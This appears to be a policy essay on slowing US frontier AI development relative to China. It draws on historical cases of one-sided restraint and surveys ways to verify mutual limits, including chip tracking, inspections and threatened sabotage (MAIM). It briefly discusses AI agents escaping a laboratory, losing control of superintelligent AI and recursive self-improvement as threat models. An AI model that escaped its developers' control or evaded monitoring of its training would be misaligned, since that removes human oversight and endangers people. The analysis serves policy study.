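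The best argument that a Chinese lead would be grave is about power. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes a scenario in which China's models are so good at hacking that China could erase Americans' bank accounts, while the United States could neither stop the attacks nor hack back. The United States could still respond in other ways, such as with sanctions or military force, but a large Chinese lead in hacking would clearly be dangerous. The Chinese government also censors and watches its own people on an enormous scale. More capable AI would let it do this with fewer officials, and so with fewer people who might refuse to obey. If China became powerful enough to impose its wishes on other countries, the result might be impossible to undo.

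Anthropic argues for defending the American lead by comparing two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened export controls, disrupted distillation and kept its advantage in compute. Anthropic would profit from both policies, but that does not mean the danger of authoritarian AI is imaginary.

The danger comes from a large and lasting lead, though, and a moderate slowdown probably wouldn't give China one. If the United States lost 6.5 months of its lead, the two countries would be level. If it fell six months behind China, it would be roughly where China is today, and China has hardly been at America's mercy. To fall much further behind, the United States would have to hold back for years without responding to what China was doing.

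Automated AI research is the main exception. If each generation of AI built a much better one within weeks, a few months' lead could grow into an overwhelming advantage. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because returns usually diminish and because chips, factories and electricity would limit progress. They may be right, but nobody has yet seen a developer fully automate its research. This possibility also makes slowing down more valuable, because people would be most likely to lose control of AI that improved this quickly, and China would gain nothing if a Chinese company lost control of a superintelligent AI.

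Suppose a slowdown reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point and raised the chance of lasting Chinese dominance by five. On average, the slowdown would be worthwhile if such dominance were less than a fifth as bad as extinction. Someone who expects a slowdown to do little for safety, or who thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction, would reject it. Someone who expects the United States to keep most of its lead should estimate an increase in the chance of Chinese dominance well below five points, which makes a slowdown easier to justify.

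However, the size of the lead may not settle the matter politically. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Unless supporters of the race can say how large a lead would be enough, their objection to slowing down will apply no matter how far ahead the United States gets.

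## Earlier cases of one-sided restraint between rival states

If the United States slowed its AI developers without any promise from China, it would be doing something states have tried before. In each of the six cases below, all since 1949, an American government had to decide whether to give up a technology that a rival might keep. In five of them, it held back to some degree. In the other, it went ahead with the hydrogen bomb against its scientists' advice, and historians can now compare that advice with what the Soviet Union was doing at the time.

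### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. The US Atomic Energy Commission then considered whether to build a "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion. According to a commission memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, a Super could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

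In October 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers met under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, although they gave it a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviets did. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, favored conditional restraint and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

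The committee's members had practical reasons for thinking restraint was safe. The United States had about 170 atomic bombs, which the majority thought would be about as effective in reprisal as a hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi added that a rival would have to test its bomb, and that other countries could very probably detect the test without inspectors. The committee also wanted more material for atomic bombs and more work on battlefield versions, so it was not proposing to disarm.

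President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. In November 1952, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

American restraint probably would not have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. The Soviet government had ordered design work in 1948, and Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who proposed the design tested in 1953, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen an American renunciation as a trick or as stupidity, and carried on either way. Truman's decision to develop the bomb may have hurried the Soviets, though. Within a month of his announcement, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to build one.

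Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the advisers who had urged restraint were basically right. He argued that if the United States had started work only after the Soviet test of 1953, it would still have had a full hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviets. By 1953 it also had more than 1,000 atomic bombs, and it had tested one more powerful than that year's Soviet device. York's argument about the military risk of restraint is persuasive, but he had the benefit of hindsight, whereas Truman had to decide a few months after American experts had misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb.

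### The pause in nuclear tests

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and asked others to do the same. The United States and Britain, which were about to begin their own tests, declined. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty would open, if the Soviets also refrained. The Soviets resumed testing that autumn and set off two more bombs in early November, but then both sides stopped. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public in many countries, and Eisenhower also hoped to slow the arms race.

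The pause in nuclear testing lasted nearly three years without a signed agreement or inspections. It ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviets resumed testing two days after saying they would. They had been preparing in secret for months, and by early November they had set off more than 50 bombs, including the largest ever exploded. The United States tested underground within two weeks but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. The pause had therefore left it somewhat less ready to test, but still able to deter an attack.

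The later treaty also began with a promise. In June 1963 President Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere again as long as other countries did not. Less than two months later the Americans, British and Soviets signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given Kennedy and Khrushchev a new reason to want a treaty.

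The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake, and the two sides disagreed about inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States keep its weapons laboratories strong, continue testing underground and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. Both countries conducted most of their nuclear tests after 1963, and they did so underground, so the treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed weapons development.

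### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American programme to build biological weapons in November 1969, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. His advisers thought such weapons were slow and unpredictable, and a country with nuclear missiles hardly needed them. Biological weapons were also cheap, so a superpower stood to gain if poorer countries believed they were not worth having. The United States destroyed its stocks but continued research on defences.

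An agreement followed quickly. The Soviet Union dropped its opposition to a British proposal for a ban in 1971, and countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. But the Americans and Soviets removed on-site inspection from the British draft (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had also approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme.

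The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In 1979, an accident at one of them, in Sverdlovsk, released anthrax and killed at least 66 people. The Americans suspected the cause but could not prove it, because Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's real extent only after the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in 1989.

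American deception may have encouraged the Soviet Union to violate the convention. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent working for the Americans told the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The FBI and the army ran this deception from 1965 until mid-1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the false messages did not affect the decision to violate the convention. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, he and Raymond Zilinskas were less certain in a history they wrote together, which said the messages might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief in a secret American programme. In either case, a state can easily disbelieve a rival's promise of restraint if it cannot check it, even when the promise is true.

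The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest example of a rival taking advantage of restraint, but the Soviets gained little by it. Leitenberg found no evidence that they could deliver the weapons to the United States, apart from Alaska. The likely targets were Western Europe, American forces there, and China, so America's allies were more exposed than America was. If Nixon had kept the American programme, it would not have protected those allies much better than nuclear weapons already did.

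### Supersonic airliners and spray cans

In March 1971 Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner. Supporters had warned that the British-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 would take over the market. The rivals carried on, and no agreement followed. None was needed, because airlines flew only 14 Concordes and the Tu-144 carried passengers for only seven months. Britain and France spent more than £1 billion on development and never recovered it, while the American company Boeing sold large numbers of its slower 747. The United States lost the roughly $1 billion it had already spent.

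In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas warns that people are too quick to explain restraint away by assuming the abandoned technology was never viable. That explanation is probably right for the supersonic airliner. The case shows that a rival's head start can be worthless, but it offers little evidence about giving up something valuable.

CFCs were more valuable, serving as propellants in spray cans and coolants in refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, but the European Community agreed only to cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30%, and its companies kept selling CFCs. The ban cost Americans little because manufacturers could switch to pumps or to other propellants,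 which were often cheaper.

The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978. World use of CFCs fell for a while, then grew again as demand rose for refrigeration, foam and solvents. In 1985, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, which strengthened the case for a treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, nine years after the US ban, countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

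The 1978 US ban on CFC aerosols probably also helped bring about an international agreement by giving American producers a commercial reason to want their foreign rivals restrained. They had already lost part of their market and feared that Congress would restrict them further while European producers carried on. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits.

### Anti-satellite missiles

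In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The following April the United States promised not to conduct "destructive, direct-ascent" anti-satellite missile tests, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reported. The promise covers missiles fired from Earth that hit something in orbit. According to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, 37 other countries had made the same promise by January 2025. The UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China among those opposed.

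The United States gave up very little by making the pledge. Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, answered critics who said that Russia and China would not follow by noting that the United States had not carried out a destructive test since 2008. It also depends on satellites more than any other country, so it has the most to lose from debris. It may still fire missiles at imaginary points in space and use anti-satellite weapons in a war, and it keeps its missile defences, which work in much the same way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that hitting a satellite can be easier than hitting a warhead, because satellites follow predictable paths.

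No destructive test by Russia or China became public in the three years after the pledge, though they may not have wanted to conduct one anyway. Russia, China and the United States have all continued with other weapons. In September 2026 the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed that the United States had weapons in orbit. A month later a Chinese satellite fired an interceptor at a missile launched from the surface, although Republic World's *China Tests Space-Based Weapon To Intercept Ground-Launched Missile* says it is unclear whether the interceptor hit. Meink said in December that the United States had limited its space weapons to discourage others, but that at some point such restraint "just becomes irresponsible", according to Mint's *China's new space weapon can intercept missiles*.

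Meink's account warns that restraint may not spread, but China's test can't have ended American restraint, because the American weapons were already in orbit. China cites Trump's plan for orbital missile defences as a threat. Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* observes that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values. The article also describes a more demanding arrangement from 1985, when Congress barred American tests against objects in space as long as Moscow also refrained. The next year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

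### What made restraint cheap or costly

| Case | Value of what the US gave up | Whether outsiders could see a violation | What rivals did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | High, so it went ahead | A test, but not research | Were already designing one | None |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Moderate | In the atmosphere, but not always underground | Stopped, then resumed in 1961 | Partial ban, 1963 |
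| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Rarely | Expanded in secret | Convention, 1972 |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Probably negative | Yes | Carried on at a loss | None |
| CFCs in aerosols, 1978 | Low | Partly | Made smaller cuts | Protocol, 1987 |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Low | Yes | Refused to join | UN resolution only |

None of these acts of restraint persuaded a rival to abandon a technology it badly wanted. They didn't do the United States serious lasting harm either, but this is weaker evidence that restraint is safe than it seems, because governments held back mainly when they had little to lose. The one time the United States thought it might be giving up something decisive, it refused to hold back. The six cases therefore don't show what would happen to a country that gave up something as valuable as frontier AI.

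Agreements followed one-sided restraint in three cases, but other events helped each time, such as the Cuban missile crisis or the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. The restraint may have contributed by showing that a country was serious, or by giving its own companies a reason to support a treaty. It did not prevent cheating. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention within its first years, and the United States remained safe because its security had never depended on Soviet compliance. To protect itself against violations, a country needs inspections, its own means of defence, or both.

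### The same tests applied to frontier AI

Frontier AI is far more useful to armies and businesses than germ weapons or spray cans. But in a slowdown, developers would keep their existing models and give up only the next one for a time, much as Oppenheimer's committee would have kept the atomic bomb and given up the hydrogen bomb. However, the atomic bomb could already destroy any city, so a bigger bomb added less than it seemed to. Today's AI models may not be good enough for the next ones to matter so little. In the British hacking test, the newest models succeeded where an earlier one never had. A country that stopped one generation too early might be unable to defend its networks against the next.

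A violation would be harder to detect than an atmospheric bomb test because training a model leaves no fallout. Satellites can photograph a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. Space weapons pose a similar problem. The Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026) explains that observers can follow a satellite's position without knowing what it is for. But frontier training needs so many chips that a secret programme would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, and Chinese companies tend to publish their best models quickly. Washington would therefore probably learn within months that a Chinese developer had pulled ahead, unless Beijing told its companies to stop publishing.

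The anti-satellite pledge suggests that commitments should cover events outsiders can recognise. Outsiders can tell when a missile has broken up a satellite, but a satellite that can repair others can also disable them, so its purpose is harder to judge. A promise not to train a dangerous model is similarly hard to verify. A promise not to release a model's weights is much easier to check, but it doesn't cover what a developer does internally.

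If a rival took the lead, the United States would still have nuclear weapons, a large conventional army and the power to impose sanctions. These should deter an open attack by a government that wants to survive. They are less useful against untraceable hacking, and they would not help if a rival lost control of its own AI.

The United States is strongest on the last test, the speed of catching up. Its leading developers have around 16 times as much compute as their Chinese competitors, so after a pause they could train new models at a pace the Chinese could hardly match. Readiness would matter, as it did in 1961. Companies could probably restart large training runs within weeks if they had kept their chips, staff and smaller experiments, but not if they had sold the chips and dismissed the staff. Even prepared companies would need months to produce a new frontier model. This advantage would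 be worth much less if a rival automated AI research during the pause, because York's kind of late start only works when the leader isn't accelerating.

On these tests, a short slowdown that the United States could reverse looks tolerable. A permanent one-sided ban looks much riskier, because the country would give up something very useful while a rival worked on it in places nobody could inspect.

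### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference between these cases and AI is commercial value. Nobody lost a profitable business when Nixon closed the biological weapons programme, and no investors expected a return from the hydrogen bomb. AI developers earn money from nearly every model and use it to pay for the next. CFCs are the closest parallel, but DuPont could hope to sell substitutes for them, while an AI company that stops training better models has no obvious substitute to sell.

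Private ownership also changes who can decide. Truman and Nixon controlled government programmes and could start or stop them by order. A president who wanted to stop a frontier developer would probably need a law, and might not know what the company had built. In 2022, Maas listed public aversion to a technology among the conditions that had made one-sided restraint possible, and thought it weak or missing for AI. The public has become more worried since, but the developers still have their own reasons to continue.

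Some differences between AI and the hydrogen bomb favour restraint. A rival learns much more from an AI model it can use than from a bomb it can only watch explode, so holding back a model can also slow the rival. The majority on Oppenheimer's committee made a weaker version of this argument when they wrote that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that the hydrogen bomb could work.

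The danger is also different. In the nuclear cases, each side most feared the other's deliberate use of the weapon. With AI, much of the danger comes from a developer losing control of its own system, and a country can reduce that risk at home whatever its rivals do, though it would still face the risk from their systems. The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk killed people who lived downwind, but AI agents that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could reach American computers over the internet.

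## Making restraint depend on what rivals do

A country that slows its own AI developers still faces the danger from developers elsewhere, so it has good reason to ask for something in return. If it agrees to hold back only if its rivals do too, negotiators have to settle what each side must do, what would end the commitment, how to detect violations and how to penalize them. Opponents of a slowdown often skip these questions and argue instead against one country holding back alone.

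### An answer to a different proposal

In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a debate between a supporter and an opponent of a pause. The supporter wants the United States and China to negotiate a mutual pause, but the opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would let China win. The supporter suggests better objections, for example that China might refuse or might sign and then cheat, and the opponent ignores them.

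Alexander says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and he quotes campaigners who don't. The group PauseAI asks mainly for a treaty that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, wants one that enough major powers declare themselves willing to join, so that no country falls behind by agreeing. But the Sanders and Casar bill now before Congress doesn't fit Alexander's claim, because its pause would end once a new American department had written safety rules, regardless of what China did.

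There is also a better reason to treat conditional restraint like unilateral restraint. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher in international relations, objects that a state gives up an advantage on faith if it can't confirm that its rival has stopped. If nobody can check an agreement, whichever side keeps it may in practice be holding back alone. Amir is right about that, so much of the case for conditional restraint depends on what inspectors could find out.

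Bessent's remark that the Chinese won't pause is a prediction about how China would answer an offer of a mutual limit. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that Chinese cooperation might change his calculation, though it might not. The United States could test the prediction by making the offer, and it wouldn't have to slow anything down until China accepted.

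The main designs are quite different from one another.

| Design | What each side does | What ends the commitment | How others find cheating | What happens to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending part of a lead | The leader slows down, and the follower promises nothing | The follower gets too close | Tests of the follower's models, and spying | The leader speeds up again |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies accept common standards and a speed limit | A change in the law, or a foreign rival catching up | Evaluators inside the companies | Fines or blocked models |
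| A US-China limit | Both countries cap some kind of development | Agreed evidence of safety, or a serious violation | Chip counts, inspections and informants | The other side resumes |
| A club with trade measures | Members follow the rules and don't sell chips to outsiders | For an outsider, joining ends the embargo | Chip tracking and inspections | Loss of chips and customers |
| Threatened sabotage | Each country avoids a bid for dominance | Nothing agreed | Spying | Hacking, and perhaps bombing |

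### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic is taking the first step in Amodei's September plan on its own by admitting outside evaluators. According to The Indian Express, they will have desks, badges, company laptops and most of the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They are supposed to check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, and to report incidents. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace.

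The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Each company would hold back because the others did too, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The White House accord of September has so far produced a few deadlines, none of which limits the rate of progress. Its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

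Finally, the United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, mainly China. Amodei would begin with narrow ones, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement might follow. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify. Meanwhile, the United States would keep its limits on chips and chipmaking tools, act against smuggling, and protect its models from theft and distillation. All this would preserve the democracies' "breathing room", a phrase of his quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

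Amodei thinks that widening the lead over the next three to five years would create more room to negotiate, but he worries that agents could become far more dangerous within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about the danger, negotiations have to start before the lead has widened. He says the steps don't have to happen strictly in order.

The Toda Peace Institute objects that if the risks are as large as he says, governance can't be limited to a coalition of democracies. It wants a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI before the next big jump in capability, and a body with wider legitimacy to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. The institute is right that countries with no AI industry would suffer too. But nearly all frontier developers are in two countries, and a deal between them could cover most of the danger much sooner than the General Assembly could.

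### Spending part of a lead

The United States could also slow down without any agreement, provided it sped up again before China got too close. This is a minimal form of conditional restraint, because it depends on how close China is and requires no commitment from China.

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China and decides never to let its lead fall below four. If American developers move at half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month each month and reaches the minimum after eight months. American AI is then four months behind where it would have been. If Chinese developers also slow to three-quarters of their usual speed because they have less to copy, the lead takes 16 months to reach the minimum, and American AI ends up eight months behind. The United States loses four months of its lead in both cases, but it gets twice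 as much time for safety work when Chinese progress depends on American progress.

A government that ties restraint to its lead over China would need a good estimate of that lead, and published estimates differ by several months. It would also need to learn of a secret Chinese model in time to respond. A single theft could erase most of the lead overnight, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one portable drive. Developers would therefore have to improve their security before slowing down.

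### A limit that both countries keep

Alexander's supporter outlines a mutual pause. The two governments would first build ways to monitor data centres. They would agree on red lines, the events that would start the pause, and green lines, the methods of control they would need to see before winding it down. Both countries could keep running existing models for the public throughout the pause.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a thousandth of today's largest. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, perhaps half a million dollars' worth of equipment, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty sets such low limits, and would restrict some research, because its drafters expect better methods to keep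 reducing the compute that a dangerous model requires. It would leave a much wider margin for error, but it would subject many universities and ordinary businesses to inspection.

An agreement to slow development can work with slower detection of cheating than an agreement to stop it. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and both countries agree to advance at half speed, but China secretly continues at full speed. The Americans take four months to find out and two more to return to full speed. By then China has gained three months, and the United States is still five months ahead. Under a complete pause, China would have gained six months, cutting the American lead to two.

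China has no such lead, so if the United States cheated on the half-speed agreement, China would end up 11 months behind instead of eight. China therefore has more reason than the United States to insist on strict verification, although American officials usually describe the problem the other way round.

The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as an equal limit. American developers have far more compute, so a freeze at current levels would leave China in second place, while an equal cap would take away the United States' largest advantage. Naval powers faced a similar problem in 1922, when they fixed the ratio of their battleship fleets. Japan later withdrew because it disliked its share.

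In *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026), Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, responds to the American debate by saying that Chinese laboratories can't yet see the risks that American ones report, and should build faster. If many Chinese developers think this way, they may not take the danger seriously until they have nearly caught up.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the talks require self-interest more than trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that Beijing worries less about its own laboratories, which it believes it can manage, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. A promise of American caution would then be valuable to China, perhaps even enough for it to accept some restraint at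 home in return.

In early September, a post by China's state broadcaster set two conditions for talks, which many observers took as official signals. The first was that both sides distinguish security threats from competition. The second was that the United States show that any rules bind its own companies, for instance through outside audits. Amodei's embedded evaluators would partly meet the second condition, though Beijing might not trust evaluators invited by an American company.

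### What inspectors could check

Frontier training is hard to hide because of its size. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 129,000 chips for 90 days. Including cooling, they would draw roughly 250 megawatts, about as much as 200,000 American homes. Satellite images can show buildings and cooling equipment that large, and electricity companies keep records. But a run of 10²⁵ operations would need only about 1,300 chips and 2.5 megawatts, and would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

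Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can learn something about how they are being used. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks on work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips and two on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, such as employees who report violations. The layers are meant to catch a cheat even if all but one fail, without revealing commercial secrets. Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined opponent.

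A chip's location is among the easier things to confirm. The chip can send a signed answer to a message from a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within two milliseconds of the server sending its message proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip had been moved to another country, but not what it was computing. To check the computation, Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should save occasional snapshots of a model while it trains. An inspector could then rerun a short stretch of the training and see whether the developer's records match.

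Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 5% of its declared chips for forbidden work, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those misused chips about 95% of the time. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. Chips smuggled into China would not be on any list unless Beijing chose to add them, and admitting that they exist would be embarrassing.

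Better algorithms are a harder problem because they can exist in a few people's heads, and they steadily reduce the number of chips a violator needs. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a run that takes 129,000 chips today would take about 2,000 in four years, and that might happen sooner if AI did its own research. Inspections would therefore work best in the first few years of an agreement, which is some reason to use those years for safety work and not treat the limit as permanent.

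Amodei's most ambitious idea for an agreement with China, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, would be especially hard to verify from outside. Agents that do AI research run on the same chips as agents that answer customers' questions, so inspectors couldn't tell them apart by measuring electricity use. People or trusted software inside the company would have to see what the agents were working on. Employees could also report violations, since a large hidden programme needs many people, but a Chinese engineer who reported his own government to foreign inspectors would be taking a terrible risk.

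Alexander's supporter thinks that monitoring data centres could be less intrusive than nuclear inspections, which may well be true for large, declared data centres. Amir replies that nobody can inspect a model the way they can inspect a reactor. This is true of algorithms and stolen weights, but much of frontier training still happens in large buildings full of chips that inspectors can count.

### Shutting out countries that refuse

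Finding a cheat is of little use unless the other side can make cheating costly. Let G be what a country gains by cheating successfully and S what it loses if inspectors catch it. Cheating pays on average if the chance of detection is below

G / (G + S).

If the loss is four times the gain, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that thinks this way. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain, the chance of detection would have to be at least 80%.

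Trade measures are one way to increase S. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whether countries enforce agreed standards on AI. Members would not import goods made using AI from uncertified countries or sell those countries the specialised inputs AI needs. A country could end the embargo by joining and letting inspectors in. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked on the same principle.

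The threat would be very effective against Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which must import nearly all their chips. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control most of the equipment for making the most advanced chips, so a fairly small club could leave a newcomer no realistic way to reach the frontier. A club would also remove developers' incentive to move to wherever the rules are loosest, as long as members applied the same conditions to data centres abroad.

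China is a much harder target because it makes some chips of its own and can retaliate. It suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals electronics makers need, but only until late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The United States has also imposed much of the penalty already, and it can't threaten to cut off chips that it doesn't sell.

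### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain rivals without a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. No country would make a bid for dominance through superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would do so because they could not risk the project succeeding, or failing and escaping control.

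The sabotage would escalate in stages. A rival would begin by spying and might then secretly damage training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power or cooling with malicious software and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The three think relations between the great powers already work something like this, and they want governments to make the situation more stable by stating which projects would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

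One real advantage of MAIM is that it requires neither trust nor a signed agreement. It could also make a treaty easier to reach, because a government that feared sabotage would have a reason to let inspectors see that its data centres were doing nothing provocative.

But deterrence needs a line that both sides can recognise. A nuclear missile launch is obvious, whereas a bid for superintelligence looks much like ordinary commercial AI until very late. Jason Ross Arnold made this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government might miss a crucial breakthrough or attack over an unimportant one. Fully automated AI research is the most natural place to draw the line, but it is also among the hardest developments for outsiders to detect.

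Sabotage may not work for long either. Developers keep backups and can restart a damaged training run. The Stuxnet software destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them fairly quickly. To stop a well-funded AI project, a rival might have to attack it repeatedly, which starts to look like a war. Threatening to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is also not very credible when nobody is sure what the data centre is about to produce.

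The threat might even make restraint harder to verify, because a government that expects attacks will bury its data centres and scatter its chips. After the incidents of 2026, a company that found intruders in its training system could not easily tell whether they came from a hostile state or from somebody's runaway agents. MAIM plausibly describes what frightened governments might do, but it seems unwise to rely on it.

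Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. In November he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### How far governments have gone

Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September, during talks in New York with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China did not publicly endorse the idea at the time, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

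The White House announced both measures after Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. In its fact sheet, it promised a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using Trump's preferred term, which the two leaders had agreed to adopt, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also reported that the next exchange was due by November.

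In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, no public statement had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent and He do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the Shenzhen summit, and in December the Free Press Journal described the status of both measures as unclear. Gong Ke, one of the Chinese experts who rejected a slowdown, wants the two governments to put the channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report.

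A working channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous mistake, though it would not restrain anyone. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know within hours that Washington had not ordered the attack.

The Shenzhen meeting produced two further announcements, both with little detail. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the understanding once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering major operations, which would cover far less. VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government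 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump then told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". He did not say when or what they would be, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Still, he had denounced globalist regulation the day before, and in September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. Another Trump-Xi summit may take place in Miami in December.

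Amir would expect the military understanding and the incident channel to last longer than a pause. He thinks such restraints need no enforcement, because a country benefits from them whatever its rivals do. A general who lets machines start a war endangers his own side first, and nobody wants a war caused by a misread alarm. He is probably right about crisis channels, but human control is less certain, since an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can.

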